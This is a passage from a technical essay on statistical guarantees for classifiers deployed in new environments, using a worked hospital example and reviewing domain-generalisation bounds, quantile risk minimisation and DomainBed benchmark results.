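No proof that uses only the mean could give a 95% limit below 1 here, because a mean of 0.20 is compatible with a fifth of all hospitals having an error rate of 1. The formula becomes informative only when A is below 0.048, and in that range Markov's inequality, which gives A/κ, is always tighter.

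Because the formula rises with A, Li and colleagues infer that a training strategy that does well on average should also do well in the worst case. Their experiments with linear classifiers on six benchmarks support this inference, since the model complexity that was best on average was very similar to the one that was best for the worst held-out domain. But the formula itself supports it only weakly, because it replaces the variance with the mean. Two classifiers with the same average risk get the same limit even if the risk of one varies far more between hospitals.

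### Ranking the next hospital among the tested ones

Suppose one more hospital is selected by the same random process as the 20 test hospitals, and the evaluator labels 200 images there. The 21 hospitals are then exchangeable, so each is equally likely to have the highest measured error rate. The chance that the new hospital's rate exceeds all the others is at most 1/21. Its measured error rate is therefore at most the largest of the 20, here 0.44, with probability at least 20/21, or 95.2%.

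This result requires no assumptions about normality, variance or bounded loss. The hospitals must be exchangeable but need not be independent, so they can be drawn without replacement from a finite register. More generally, the k-th smallest of K measured rates is an upper limit for the next hospital with probability at least k/(K + 1). The second-largest rate, 0.35, is therefore a limit with probability at least 19/21, or about 90%. A 99% limit requires at least 99 hospitals.

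The probability averages over both the test sample and the next hospital. A director who already knows that the next hospital has an unusually old scanner can't rely on it, because that hospital is no longer a random draw. To make a statement about the test sample alone, the evaluator can bound the share of hospitals with rates below the largest of the 20. With 95% confidence, that share is at least 0.05^(1/20), or 86%. Raising that bound to 95% at the same confidence takes 59 test hospitals.

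The limit of 0.44 applies to an error rate measured on a sample of the same size, 200 images. If the next hospital labelled only 20 images, its measured rate would be noisier and would exceed 0.44 more often. A limit on the true risk must also allow for noise, which raises it to about 0.50 for these hospitals. A hospital with a true error rate just above 0.50 would have more than 88 errors in 200 images, and so a measured rate above 0.44, about 95.2% of the time. A new hospital's measured rate exceeds the largest of the 20 hospitals' measured rates at most 1/21 of the time, so its true risk exceeds the adjusted limit at most (1/21)/0.952, or 5%, of the time.

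Conformal prediction applies the ranking argument to individual predictions. The system outputs a set of labels that should contain the correct one with a stated probability. If the classifier assigns a probability to each label, an image's score can be defined as 1 minus the probability of its correct label. The evaluator uses test images to choose a threshold q, and the set for a new image contains every label that would give the image a score of at most q if that label were correct.

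The evaluator cannot validly rank the new image's score among all 4,000 test scores, as they would with a single source of data, because the test images come in groups of 200 and an image from a new hospital is not exchangeable with them. One remedy is to pick one image at random from each test hospital and set q to the largest of the 20 scores. A random image from the next hospital is then a 21st draw of the same kind, so its set contains the correct label with probability at least 20/21.

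This guarantee still allows the errors to concentrate in a few hospitals. To limit that, the evaluator can rank hospitals instead of images. For each test hospital, let q_k be the smallest threshold at which the sets contain the correct label for 180 of its 200 images. If the evaluator sets q to the largest of these 20 thresholds, the sets will contain the correct label for at least 180 of 200 images at the next hospital, again with probability at least 20/21 over both draws.

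A prediction set that contains both "disease present" and "disease absent" is always correct but doesn't help a doctor, so the size of the sets matters as much as their coverage. In *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization*, Tsibulsky, Nevo and Shalit (2025) make this criticism of a method for several domains that Dunn and co-authors published in 2018. They also object that the method controls the average risk over domains rather than the number of domains where it performs poorly.

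### The whole distribution of environment risks

Some evaluators would prefer a statement about every threshold at once, such as the shares of hospitals with error rates above 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality provides it. For K independent draws of any variable, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the observed share at or above every threshold differs from the true share by at most

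√( ln(2/δ) / (2K) ).

With 20 hospitals, the slack is 0.30. If only underestimates of the share matter, ln(1/δ) replaces ln(2/δ) and the slack falls to 0.27. Both numbers equal the corresponding Hoeffding radii, but here the bounds hold for all thresholds at once, so the evaluator may choose a threshold after seeing the results.

The inequality applies directly to the measured error rates. Applying it to the true risks is harder, because label noise averages out in the mean but still distorts the share of hospitals above a threshold. If every hospital had a true error rate of 0.20 and supplied only 10 images each, about 12% of hospitals would have a measured rate of 0.40 or more, although none has a true rate that high. If every hospital had a true rate of 0.40, about 38% would have measured rates below it. Adding more hospitals would make the estimates of these shares more precise but would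 not remove the error.

Theorem 4.1 of Najafi and colleagues therefore shifts the threshold. With probability at least 1 − δ over the test hospitals and their images, for all λ at once,

P( L_D(w) ≥ λ ) ≤ (share of test hospitals with L̂_k(w) ≥ λ − s) + √( ln(2(K + 1)/δ) / (2K) ),

where s = √( ln((K + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

The proof follows the one for their bound on the average loss, but applies the DKW inequality instead of Hoeffding's to the K true risks. It again splits the failure probability equally among K + 1 statements. When all of them hold, no test hospital's true risk exceeds its measured rate by more than s, so every hospital with a true risk of at least λ has a measured rate of at least λ − s.

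For the 20 hospitals, s is 0.12 and the slack is 0.41. The bound on the share is at least 0.41, even for an error rate of 1, so it gives no upper limit on the next hospital's error rate at a level near 95%. It does show that the median hospital's true error rate is at most 0.47.

Much of the slack comes from splitting the failure probability equally. An evaluator could use the one-sided DKW inequality, assign it 0.04 of the 0.05, and divide the remaining 0.01 among the 20 hospitals. The slack would fall to 0.28, while the shift would rise only to 0.14. The table compares upper limits on the share of hospitals at or above each of three error rates, at 95% confidence over the test sample. The exact binomial limit applies to a single threshold that the evaluator chose in advance.

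| Error rate | Observed share | Exact binomial, measured rates | One-sided DKW, measured rates | Theorem 4.1, true risks | Theorem 4.1 with the uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |

Even for true risks, an evaluator interested in a single threshold can get a much tighter bound than those in the last two columns. Suppose the evaluator wants to bound the share of hospitals with a true error rate of 0.50 or more. At least 93% of such hospitals would have a measured rate of 0.45 or more on 200 images. None of the 20 sampled hospitals did, so the share of hospitals with measured rates that high is at most 0.139. The share with true rates of 0.50 or more is then at most 0.139/0.93, or 0.15. Theorem 4.1 is less precise because it needs a separate guarantee for each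 hospital, which this calculation avoids.

The theorem is better suited to federated networks with many clients. Najafi and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients with 1,000 examples each, using four image datasets and randomly changing each client's images, mix of labels, or both. They computed the bounds from 500 clients and checked them against the other 500. With these sample sizes and 95% confidence, the slack is 0.10 and the shift is 0.07. The bounds held, as expected, because the simulation drew every client independently from one meta-distribution.

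### Training for a quantile

In 2022 Eastwood and colleagues proposed using the distribution of environment risks to train predictors as well as to assess them. Their method, quantile risk minimisation, selects the predictor with the lowest α-quantile of environment risk. The next environment's risk is at or below this quantile with probability at least α. At α = 0.5 the objective is the median risk, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst-case risk.

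Only the risks in the training environments are available, so the algorithm smooths them by placing a small normal distribution around each risk and averaging these distributions. It then adjusts the predictor to lower the α-quantile of the result. The smoothing lets the estimated quantile exceed the largest observed risk. With the default smoothing rule, the 20 measured rates in the example would give estimates of 0.40 for α = 0.95 and 0.48 for α = 0.99, with no guarantee for either.

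The accompanying theorem bounds the error of such estimates after training. With high probability over the training data, the estimated α-quantile is within ε₁ of the true quantile at the slightly lower level α − ε₂, simultaneously for every predictor in the class. The error ε₁ goes to zero as the number of examples per environment grows, and ε₂ goes to zero as the number of environments grows.

The constants in the detailed version imply that it requires about 130,000 environments for ε₂ = 0.05 at 95% confidence, even for a single predictor with no smoothing bias. With the one-sided DKW inequality, 600 are enough for a fixed predictor. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that a tight bound requires many environments, and rely on experiments to show that the method is useful with fewer.

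The most relevant experiment used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs in which each camera location is an environment. The task is to identify 182 species, with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing. The baseline was empirical risk minimisation, which simply minimises the average training loss. The test risks below are on a loss scale that can exceed 1:

| Training method | Mean | Median | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
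|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Quantile, α = 0.50 | 1.11 | 0.68 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| Quantile, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Training to minimize a high quantile of risk reduced the upper tail and, unexpectedly, the mean. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that the 48 test cameras may be too few to represent the training cameras, or may come from a different distribution. Each entry in the worst-camera column also depends on a single location.

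On OGB-MolPCBA, a molecular dataset with 43,793 test domains, the mean risk hardly changed, from 0.051 for the baseline to 0.053 for α = 0.99, while the worst risk fell from 16.04 to 7.16. But these domains contain only 3.6 examples on average, so much of the measured spread may be noise within domains, as with hospitals that have 10 images each.

Another test used coloured digits, where colour predicts the class in training but misleads in testing. The quantile method's accuracy was 71.4%, compared with 27.9% for the baseline, 71.6% for a competing method and 72.1% for a model trained on grey digits. This test provides little evidence about the probability α, because there were only two training domains and the test domain reversed the relation between colour and class. The researchers also chose the settings of all methods by their performance on the test domain. On five standard benchmarks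 with four or six domains each, too few to compare quantiles, the quantile method's average accuracy was 64.1%, against 63.3% for the baseline and 64.6% for the best method.

Tsibulsky and colleagues also assume a distribution over domains, but argue that any predictor limited to a single label will do badly in some of them. They train predictors that output sets of labels, and count a domain as a failure if the predictor misses too many examples of any one class. In diagnosis, a predictor that missed too many sick patients would fail even if it did well on healthy ones. They aim to keep the share of failing domains low with the smallest possible sets.

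Their theory also shows why training for such a goal is harder than testing for it. If there are two or more input features and the domains are unrestricted, then for any number of domains, there is a collection of that size on which linear predictors can produce every pattern of successes and failures. No number of training domains can therefore guarantee that the observed share of failures is close to the true share for all linear predictors at once. Tsibulsky and colleagues obtain a guarantee by assuming that the inputs in each class are normally distributed, with the same covariance in every domain up to a scale factor. Evaluating a fixed predictor requires no such assumption, because an exact binomial limit applies to the share of failures among randomly drawn test hospitals.

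## Bounds from the training environments and how the test estimate completes them

Source-environment bounds can in principle limit a classifier's average risk using only data from the training environments, but with 12 training hospitals they are vacuous. In the bound by Li and colleagues, one term alone is 1.28. Such bounds are more useful for explaining why a learning method works in new environments and how many training environments it may need. A developer can then use the test estimate to get a number for the classifier's average risk.

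### Why the training error is too low

Suppose a developer has 100 classifiers, each with an average risk of exactly 0.20, and measures all of them at the same 12 hospitals. Each classifier's mean error rate has a standard error of √(0.0080/12) = 0.026. If the 100 means are independent and normally distributed, the lowest will be about 0.135, because the smallest of 100 draws lies on average 2.5 standard deviations below the mean. If the developer keeps that classifier and reports 0.135, the report understates its risk by about a third, even though every measurement was made correctly. Testing on unlimited images from the same hospitals would raise the lowest mean only to 0.139, because most of the variation in the means comes from how well each classifier happens to suit those 12 hospitals.

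Training makes a similar selection from a much larger set of predictors. A source-environment bound has to hold for whichever predictor the algorithm selects, so it limits the largest gap between average risk and training error over the whole class. This is why the bound includes a complexity term. A test at new hospitals doesn't need that term because the predictor is fixed before the test begins.

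### Rademacher complexity and Theorem 1

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of predictors can fit pure noise. Take k labelled examples and give each a random sign σ_i, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The complexity of a class F on these examples is

R_k(F) = E[ max over w in F of (1/k) Σ_i σ_i ℓ(w(x_i), y_i) ],

where the expectation is over the signs. It is large if, for most patterns of signs, the class contains a predictor with high losses on the examples marked +1 and low losses on the rest. With only one predictor, the signs cancel on average and the complexity is zero. If the class can produce every pattern of errors, the complexity is 1/2, the largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1. For M predictors, it is at most √(ln M/(2k)).

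Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues uses this measure twice. With m source environments, n examples in each and a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every w in F at once, with probability at least 1 − 2δ:

L(w) ≤ L̂_S(w) + 2R_mn(F) + 2R_m(F) + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2mn) ) + 3√( ln(2/δ)/(2m) ).

L̂_S(w) is the training error, 0.12 in the example. R_mn is the complexity on all 2,400 training images and bounds overfitting to the images. R_m is the complexity on 12 images, one from each hospital, and bounds overfitting to the hospitals. The last two terms, the sampling terms, allow for an unlucky draw and do not depend on the class. (The paper uses m and n the other way round.)

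The proof uses the source risk, L_S(w), which is the mean of the true environment risks at the 12 source hospitals. It bounds the largest gap between source risk and training error, and the largest gap between average risk and source risk. Both bounds use McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to any function that no single observation can change much. Replacing one image changes the first gap by at most 1/(mn), but replacing one hospital can change the second by as much as 1/m.

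Li and colleagues apply McDiarmid's inequality twice. The first application shows that the largest gap is close to its expected value, which is at most twice the expected complexity. The second replaces the expected complexity with its value on the actual data. The first adds one square-root term and the second adds two, which explains the factor of 3.

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.025, the sampling term for images is 0.09, and the one for hospitals is 3√(4.38/24) = 1.28. Even for a class with no complexity, the bound would be 0.12 + 0.09 + 1.28 = 1.49. With the same training error and 200 images per hospital, the developer would need at least 30 source hospitals to bring the bound below 1.

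The complexity terms loosen the bound further. A linear classifier with 11 input features can label 12 images in general position in every possible way, so R_12 reaches its maximum of 1/2 and adds 1 to the bound.

Cao and Chen, in *Mixup-Induced Domain Extrapolation for Domain Generalization*, derived a source bound with smaller constants. It belongs to the PAC-Bayes family, which measures complexity by how far training moves a probability distribution over predictors from its starting point. Their environment term is

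√( (A + ln(m/δ)) / (2(m − 1)) ),

where A is proportional to that movement. The table sets A to zero and compares the result with the sampling term in Theorem 1 and with Hoeffding's one-sided bound for a fixed predictor, all at 95% confidence:

| Bound | Environment term, 12 hospitals | Hospitals needed for a term of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, sampling term | 1.28 | 7,888 |
| Cao and Chen, A = 0 | 0.50 | 2,134 |
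| Hoeffding, new test hospitals | 0.35 | 600 |

Setting A to zero means that training had no effect, so the second row is a best case. Cao and Chen also include a separate term for images, which is at least 0.16 here. With a fixed number of images per hospital, this term slowly increases as the number of environments grows, because it is an average over environments and contains ln m. Cao and Chen state instead that it vanishes.

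A developer who chooses from a short list can get a tighter bound from Hoeffding's inequality, corrected for the number of predictors. If the list of 100 classifiers is complete before anyone sees the source data, the radius for 12 hospitals is 0.56, so a listed classifier with an error rate of 0.12 would have an average risk of at most 0.68. Theorem 1, with the general limit on the list's complexity, gives a radius of 2.4.

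### A missing term in the later version

A revised version of the paper appeared in 2024 with more authors and a new title, *On the Limitations of General Purpose Domain Generalisation Methods* (Gouk, Bohdal and colleagues, 2022). It replaces the two sampling terms with a single one, 5√( ln(3/δ)/(2mn) ), and the bound now holds with probability 1 − δ. For the 12 hospitals this term is only 0.15. The revised theorem covers only cases without concept shift.

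The new constant is too small. Suppose a fixed classifier makes no errors at 85% of hospitals and mislabels every image at the other 15%, whose images look different. Its average risk is 0.15, and both complexity terms are zero because the class contains one predictor. A random sample of 12 hospitals includes none of the bad ones with probability 0.85 to the power 12, or 14%. The training error is then zero and the bound is 0.146, below the true risk. The bound therefore fails 14% of the time, while 95% confidence allows at most 5%.

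The mistake is in the step from averages to probabilities. Gouk and colleagues bound the gap between average risk and source risk only on average over draws of hospitals. They then add a term for chance variation in the sample of images, but none for chance variation in the sample of hospitals. The missing term shrinks as 1/√m, not 1/√(mn). Their bound on the expected gap is unaffected, but a probability statement requires the term from the first version.

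### What the classifier reveals about its training hospitals

Dong and colleagues measure overfitting by how much the finished predictor reveals about the environments that trained it. They write the predictor as W, a random variable, because a different draw of source hospitals would have produced a different classifier. I(W; D_i) is the mutual information between the predictor and the i-th source hospital. It is zero if seeing the classifier does not help anyone guess which hospital that was. For losses between 0 and 1, Theorem 8 is

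P( |L_S(W) − L(W)| ≥ ε ) ≤ (1/(mε√2)) Σ_i √I(W; D_i) + (1/ε) E|L_D(W) − L(W)|.

In the last term, D is a new hospital drawn independently of W, so the expectation is the typical distance between one hospital's risk and the average, and adding source hospitals does not reduce it. We can estimate this distance from the 20 test results, whose mean absolute deviation from 0.20 is 0.067, or roughly 0.064 after allowing for label noise.

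With a spread of 0.067, the bound is weak even if the classifier contains no information about its training hospitals. It limits the probability of a gap of 0.08 or more to 0.84, and its radius at 95% confidence is 1.34. As in Theorem 25, the bound doesn't let hospitals above and below the average offset each other. If the classifier were independent of 12 independent hospitals, Chebyshev's inequality with τ² = 0.0072 would limit the same probability to 0.09.

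The spread disappears if the question is only how biased the source data are. The first part of Theorem 22 limits the expected difference between average risk and training error to

(1/m) Σ_i √( I(W; D_i)/2 ) + (1/(mn)) Σ_i Σ_j √( I(W; Z_ij | D_i)/2 ),

where Z_ij is the j-th training example from hospital i. The first sum covers what the classifier learned about particular hospitals, and the second covers what it learned about particular images within them. They bound the participation gap and the out-of-sample gap that Yuan and colleagues defined for federated learning.

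If the source hospitals are independent, the first sum is at most √(I/(2m)), where I is the information the classifier carries about all of them together. With m = 12 hospitals, this bound is below 0.08 only if I is no more than 0.15 nats, less than a quarter of a bit. If training chooses among 100 classifiers, I can be as large as ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which gives a bound of 0.44.

I(W; D_i) is hard to compute for a neural network, but a developer can try to reduce it. Theorem 9 shows that it is at most the sum, over all training steps, of the information each update carries about the hospital. Dong and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the source environments' gradients and between their representations.

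Averaged over seven benchmark datasets, their method was 71.2% accurate, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training. Most of the gain came from a dataset of coloured digits, where accuracy rose from 57.8% to 72.0%. The average gain on the other six was about 0.6 percentage points. The researchers used data from the target domains to select the settings of every method, so these scores are not test estimates for fixed predictors.

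### Reading the gap between 0.12 and 0.20

Dong and colleagues connect the two kinds of bound through L(W), which neither the developer nor the evaluator observes. If the source risk and the test risk differ by at least ε, then at least one of them must be some distance from the average risk. For any λ between 0 and 1,

P( |L_S(W) − L_T(W)| ≥ ε ) ≤ P( |L_S(W) − L(W)| ≥ λε ) + P( |L_T(W) − L(W)| ≥ (1 − λ)ε ).

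Theorem 8 addresses the first probability, which depends on the learning algorithm. The second concerns a predictor that is independent of the test environments, so bounds for a fixed predictor apply, including Theorems 11 and 18 from the same paper.

Combining Theorem 8 for the source side with the corresponding bound for dependent test hospitals includes the spread of 0.067 twice. Even with no mutual information and the best λ, the result is informative only for gaps above 0.27. The evaluator can replace the test-hospital bound with data. The 95% t-interval for the average risk L(w) is 0.16 to 0.24, which is 0.04 to 0.12 above the training error.

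Some of this excess could be luck, since the 12 source hospitals may have been easier than most. If training had caused no overfitting and the source error rates varied as much as the test error rates, the difference between the means of 12 source hospitals and 20 test hospitals would have a standard error of √(0.0080/12 + 0.0080/20) = 0.033. A difference of at least 0.08 in either direction would then occur about 2% of the time. Overfitting is therefore the more likely explanation for at least part of the gap, although this calculation can't show whether the classifier overfitted to images or to hospitals.

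Withheld images would show how much of the gap comes from overfitting to images and how much from the change of hospitals. If the developer had set aside 50 images at each source hospital and the classifier had mislabelled 15% of them, overfitting to images would account for about 0.03 of the gap. The other 0.05 would come from the change of hospitals, through overfitting to the source hospitals or luck. The 600 withheld images would give an estimate of the source risk with a standard error of about 0.015.

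The source bounds are consistent with the observed gap but can't predict its size. Even without its complexity term, Theorem 1 allows a gap of 1.37, 17 times the one the evaluator found. The test also can't fill in Theorem 8 completely, because 0.067 is the spread for one classifier, while the theorem averages over all the classifiers that training might have produced.

### How many environments a learner needs

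Both complexity bounds and lower bounds suggest that a learner's excess risk, the gap between its risk and that of the best predictor in the class, falls in proportion to 1/√m in difficult cases. Gouk and colleagues prove the lower bound by mixing two extremes. If all m hospitals have the same distribution, the mn images are independent and the number of hospitals does not matter. If each hospital has one image repeated n times, the learner effectively has m examples. No algorithm can avoid the second case, so they conclude that no general-purpose method can substantially outperform empirical risk minimisation.

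Repetition within hospitals is not the only obstacle. In 2024, Wang, Wu and Zhang, in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, proved a lower bound for a learner that knows every source environment's distribution exactly. In their construction, each environment has its own randomly drawn version of the correct labels. Unlimited data from one environment reveal that version perfectly but amount to only one vote on the labels that work best overall. For any algorithm, the excess risk in the worst case is at least

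c · min( (V − 1)/(mh), √( (V − 1)/m ) ).

V is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs it can label in every possible way. The number h, between 0 and 1, sets a minimum level of agreement between environments, and c is an unspecified constant. When agreement is low, achieving an excess risk of ε requires a number of environments proportional to V/ε². Because c is unknown, we can't use the theorem to determine whether 12 hospitals are too few for the invented classifier.

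Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained nine algorithms on coloured and rotated digits, with between 2 and 192 training environments. In the coloured set, the environments differed in how strongly colour went with the label. The digit's shape predicted the label 75% of the time, and colour carried no information in the test environment, so 75% was the best possible accuracy there. Empirical risk minimisation reached the following accuracies:

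| Training environments | Accuracy | Shortfall from 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.0% | 8.0 points |
| 10 | 72.3% | 2.7 points |
| 30 | 73.3% | 1.7 points |
| 192 | 74.4% | 0.6 points |

From 10 environments on, the shortfall is almost exactly proportional to 1/√m. Invariant risk minimisation, a method designed for shifts like this one, was well behind at 4 environments (55.0%) and still slightly behind at 192 (72.9%).

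The experiment favoured large numbers of environments, though. The researchers drew the strength of the colour signal uniformly across its whole range, so opposite signals cancelled out in a large pool. The pool then resembled the single test environment, which lay at the middle of the range. Each environment also supplied about 7,000 images, so larger pools contained more training data.

Restrictions on how environments differ can lower the requirement. Suppose there is no concept shift and no image is more than ρ times as likely at one hospital as at another. Gouk and colleagues show that the expected excess risk of empirical risk minimisation is then at most 2ρ times the expected complexity on all mn images, plus (ρ − 1) times the expected training error. Both parts depend on the number of hospitals only through the total number of images. With ρ = 1.5 and an expected training error of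 0.12, the second part is 0.06. However, if a hospital's scanner leaves its own unique stamp on every image, ρ is infinite and the bound is useless.

The November 2026 bound by Wang, Bai and colleagues depends more gradually on similarity, through a quantity C that measures how much the environments differ. With the curvature constant κ set to 1, keeping the gap between average risk and source risk below 0.05 at 95% confidence requires 590 environments when C = 1.1 and about 112,000 when C = 20. These figures are for a single predictor chosen in advance, so a learner would need even more.

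### The domain shattering dimension

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, set the learner a different goal: to find a predictor whose error rate is at most a threshold t in all but a small share γ of environments. They assume that at least one predictor in the class has an error rate safely below t in every environment.

The number of environments then depends on how freely predictors in the class can succeed in some environments while failing in others. For a margin α, the class shatters a set of environments if, for every subset, some predictor in the class has an error rate below t − α in every environment in the subset and above t in every other environment in the set. The domain shattering dimension, G, is the size of the largest set the class shatters.

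With t = 0.30 and α = 0.10, shattering two hospitals takes four predictors. One has an error rate below 0.20 at both hospitals, one has an error rate above 0.30 at both, and the other two each have an error rate below 0.20 at a different hospital and above 0.30 at the other. If every predictor with an error rate below 0.20 at one hospital has an error rate of at most 0.30 at all the others, the dimension is at most 1, however complex the class is otherwise.

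The learning rule picks the predictor whose highest error rate at any source hospital is lowest. With enough images per hospital, the share of hospitals above the threshold is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

( G ln² m + ln(1/δ) ) / m.

The proof treats each environment as a single example. Each predictor labels an environment 1 if its error rate there is above t and 0 if it is below t − α, and leaves it unlabelled in between. The learner has found a predictor that labels every source environment 0, which is the case classical learning theory covers. Dwork and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (G + ln(1/δ))/m for a slightly enlarged family of environments. The dimension is at most of order V ln(1/α), so any class learnable from one environment is learnable across environments under their assumption.

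This requirement grows as 1/γ, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the lower bound of Wang, Wu and Zhang can grow as 1/ε². The difference comes mainly from the assumption that some predictor succeeds everywhere, though the two results also concern different quantities. Dwork and colleagues give an example with two predictors. One has an error rate of 0.30 in every environment, and the other has an error rate of 0 in half the environments and 0.50 in the rest. Empirical risk minimisation selects the second because its average error is lower, at 0.25, even though it fails the threshold of 0.30 in half the environments.

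A bound on the share of hospitals with high error rates also bounds the average risk. If at most 5% of hospitals have an error rate above 0.30, the average risk is at most 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.335. But the published bound has unspecified constants, so a developer can't use it to calculate γ for 12 hospitals. For a finished classifier, an evaluator can bound the share of hospitals above 0.30 with the exact binomial method.

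### When no hospital can be spared for testing

Withholding hospitals from training can increase the predictor's excess risk. If excess risk falls as 1/√m, training on all 32 hospitals in the example instead of 12 would reduce it by about 39%. The choice is harder for a developer with only 12 hospitals, because setting 4 aside would leave 8 for training, and even a perfect result at those 4 could not guarantee an average risk below 0.53 at 95% confidence.

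Leave-one-environment-out validation uses every hospital for both training and testing. The developer trains a classifier on 11 hospitals, tests it on the twelfth, repeats this with each hospital left out once, and averages the 12 error rates. Each classifier is trained without data from its test hospital, so it is fixed with respect to that hospital. If the hospitals are independent, the average is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected average risk of a classifier trained by the same procedure on 11 hospitals.

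The estimate will usually be slightly higher than the risk of the final classifier, which the developer trains on all 12 hospitals, since one more hospital tends to help. Its uncertainty is harder to assess because the 12 results are dependent. Any two of the 12 classifiers share 10 of their 11 training hospitals, and the hospital used to test one classifier helps to train the others, so neither the t-interval nor the bounds for independent bounded losses apply.

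The method is more dependable for choosing between settings. Li and colleagues compared it with validation on withheld images from the source environments, which estimates the source risk and so tends to be too optimistic about new environments. They trained linear classifiers on six benchmarks, using image features from two pre-trained networks for five of them and raw pixels for the sixth. In all 11 comparisons, leaving out whole environments led to stronger regularisation (a heavier penalty on complex classifiers). Accuracy in new environments was never more than 0.2 points lower than with withheld images, and on photographs from wildlife cameras it rose from 38.8% to 45.4% with one network and from 33.1% to 37.1% with the other.

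This agrees with Theorem 1, which adds a term for overfitting to hospitals to the term for images and so favours simpler predictors. But each benchmark has only 4 to 10 environments, and a single environment can determine the result of a comparison. In one test on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the average gain of 1.4 points came entirely from the photographs, and accuracy fell slightly on the other three. An earlier study of neural networks by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had favoured withheld images. Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the earlier study's limited search over settings.

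If the developer tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, that error will be too low for the same reason the training error is. The developer can correct this with an outer round of validation, which leaves out each hospital in turn and repeats the whole search using only the other 11. This multiplies the number of training runs. Ordinary leave-one-out validation took so much computation that Wang, Wu and Zhang stopped at 30 environments when they used it.

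Source-environment bounds become competitive when the number of environments is very large. With 100,000 phones in a federated network, the sampling term for environments in Theorem 1 is 0.014, and the complexity of the class determines whether the bound is useful. The bound also covers every predictor in the class, so it remains valid for any new version the developer trains on the same data, whereas a test estimate applies only to the version the evaluator tested.

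After the test, the developer of the hospital classifier could retrain it on all 32 hospitals. The new version would probably have a lower average risk, but the estimate of 0.20 applies only to the fixed predictor that was tested, and the evaluator would need new hospitals to measure the improvement.

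## What existing benchmarks can show

Few public benchmarks resemble the hospital test, with its 20 randomly drawn environments. Many contain only three to six hand-picked environments. The error bars in their tables measure how much the result changes when training is repeated. For one popular dataset, the reported error is 0.5 percentage points, but an interval that treats its four environments as a random sample extends about 15 points either way. Benchmarks with hundreds of cameras or users are much more informative about average risk if researchers assign environments to the test set at random.

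Most of the scores below come from networks developed around 2020 and are far from current performance. They are useful because the researchers published separate accuracies for different environments.

### Four environments at a time

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed of seven image datasets with 31 environments in total. In PACS, for example, the environments are art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, and in TerraIncognita they are four camera locations where wildlife was photographed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained on the others, and measured accuracy on the hidden one. Covering nine algorithms and three ways of choosing settings required training 45,900 neural networks.

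The table shows the results of empirical risk minimisation (ERM) on the five datasets that are not made of handwritten digits. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy in each environment, using the same t-interval as for the hospitals.

| Dataset | Environments | Mean accuracy | Printed error | Standard deviation between environments | 95% t-interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
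| PACS | 4 | 85.7% | ±0.5 | 9.2 | 71 to 100 |
| VLCS | 4 | 77.4% | ±0.3 | 14.5 | 54 to 100 |
| Office-Home | 4 | 67.5% | ±0.5 | 11.5 | 49 to 86 |
| TerraIncognita | 4 | 47.2% | ±0.4 | 9.0 | 33 to 61 |
| DomainNet | 6 | 41.2% | ±0.2 | 20.3 | 20 to 62 |

Hoeffding's inequality gives a two-sided 95% interval of ±68 percentage points for four environments and ±55 for six, so the guaranteed intervals are close to useless.

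The reported error is a standard error over three repeats of the whole study, each with new settings, new starting weights and a new split of the images. This is more thorough than the usual practice of changing only the random seed, and it estimates how far the PACS average would move if another laboratory repeated the work on the same four kinds of picture. The estimate is rough because there are only three repeats, so a standard error of 0.5 corresponds to a 95% interval of about ±2.2 points. Every repeat also uses the same four environments, so more repeats would not show how accuracy varies from one environment to another.

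The t-intervals in the table are only an indication of scale, for two reasons. Each accuracy comes from a different network, because hiding a different environment changes the training data. The mean therefore describes a training procedure, as in leave-one-environment-out validation, and the accuracies it averages are dependent. More importantly, art, cartoons, photographs and sketches were not sampled from a list of picture styles, so it is hard to name the population whose average risk the PACS mean would estimate. The four camera locations in TerraIncognita are easier to regard as a sample, although a small one.

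Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves questioned the datasets, asking why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to classify cartoons when a developer who needed to classify cartoons could label some. They suggested medical images from different hospitals and driving in different cities as more realistic tasks. These tasks would also be better suited to estimating average risk, since researchers can list and sample hospitals and cities.

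### Comparing two algorithms

Most papers use these datasets to rank algorithms, and a ranking needs less data than an estimate of average risk. An environment that is difficult for one algorithm is usually difficult for another, so the difference between their accuracies varies less than either accuracy does. For two predictors w and w′ tested in the same environments,

Var( L̂_k(w) − L̂_k(w′) ) = Var( L̂_k(w) ) + Var( L̂_k(w′) ) − 2 Cov( L̂_k(w), L̂_k(w′) ).

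The last term can cancel nearly all of the other two. On Office-Home, an algorithm called Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different environments, was more accurate than ERM by 2.0, 1.3, 0.8 and 1.9 points in the four environments. The mean gain is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.28. If the two algorithms had been tested in separate environments with the same spread, the standard error would have been 8.1. The paired 95% interval for the gain is 0.6 to 2.4 points, while the interval for each algorithm's accuracy is more than 35 points wide.

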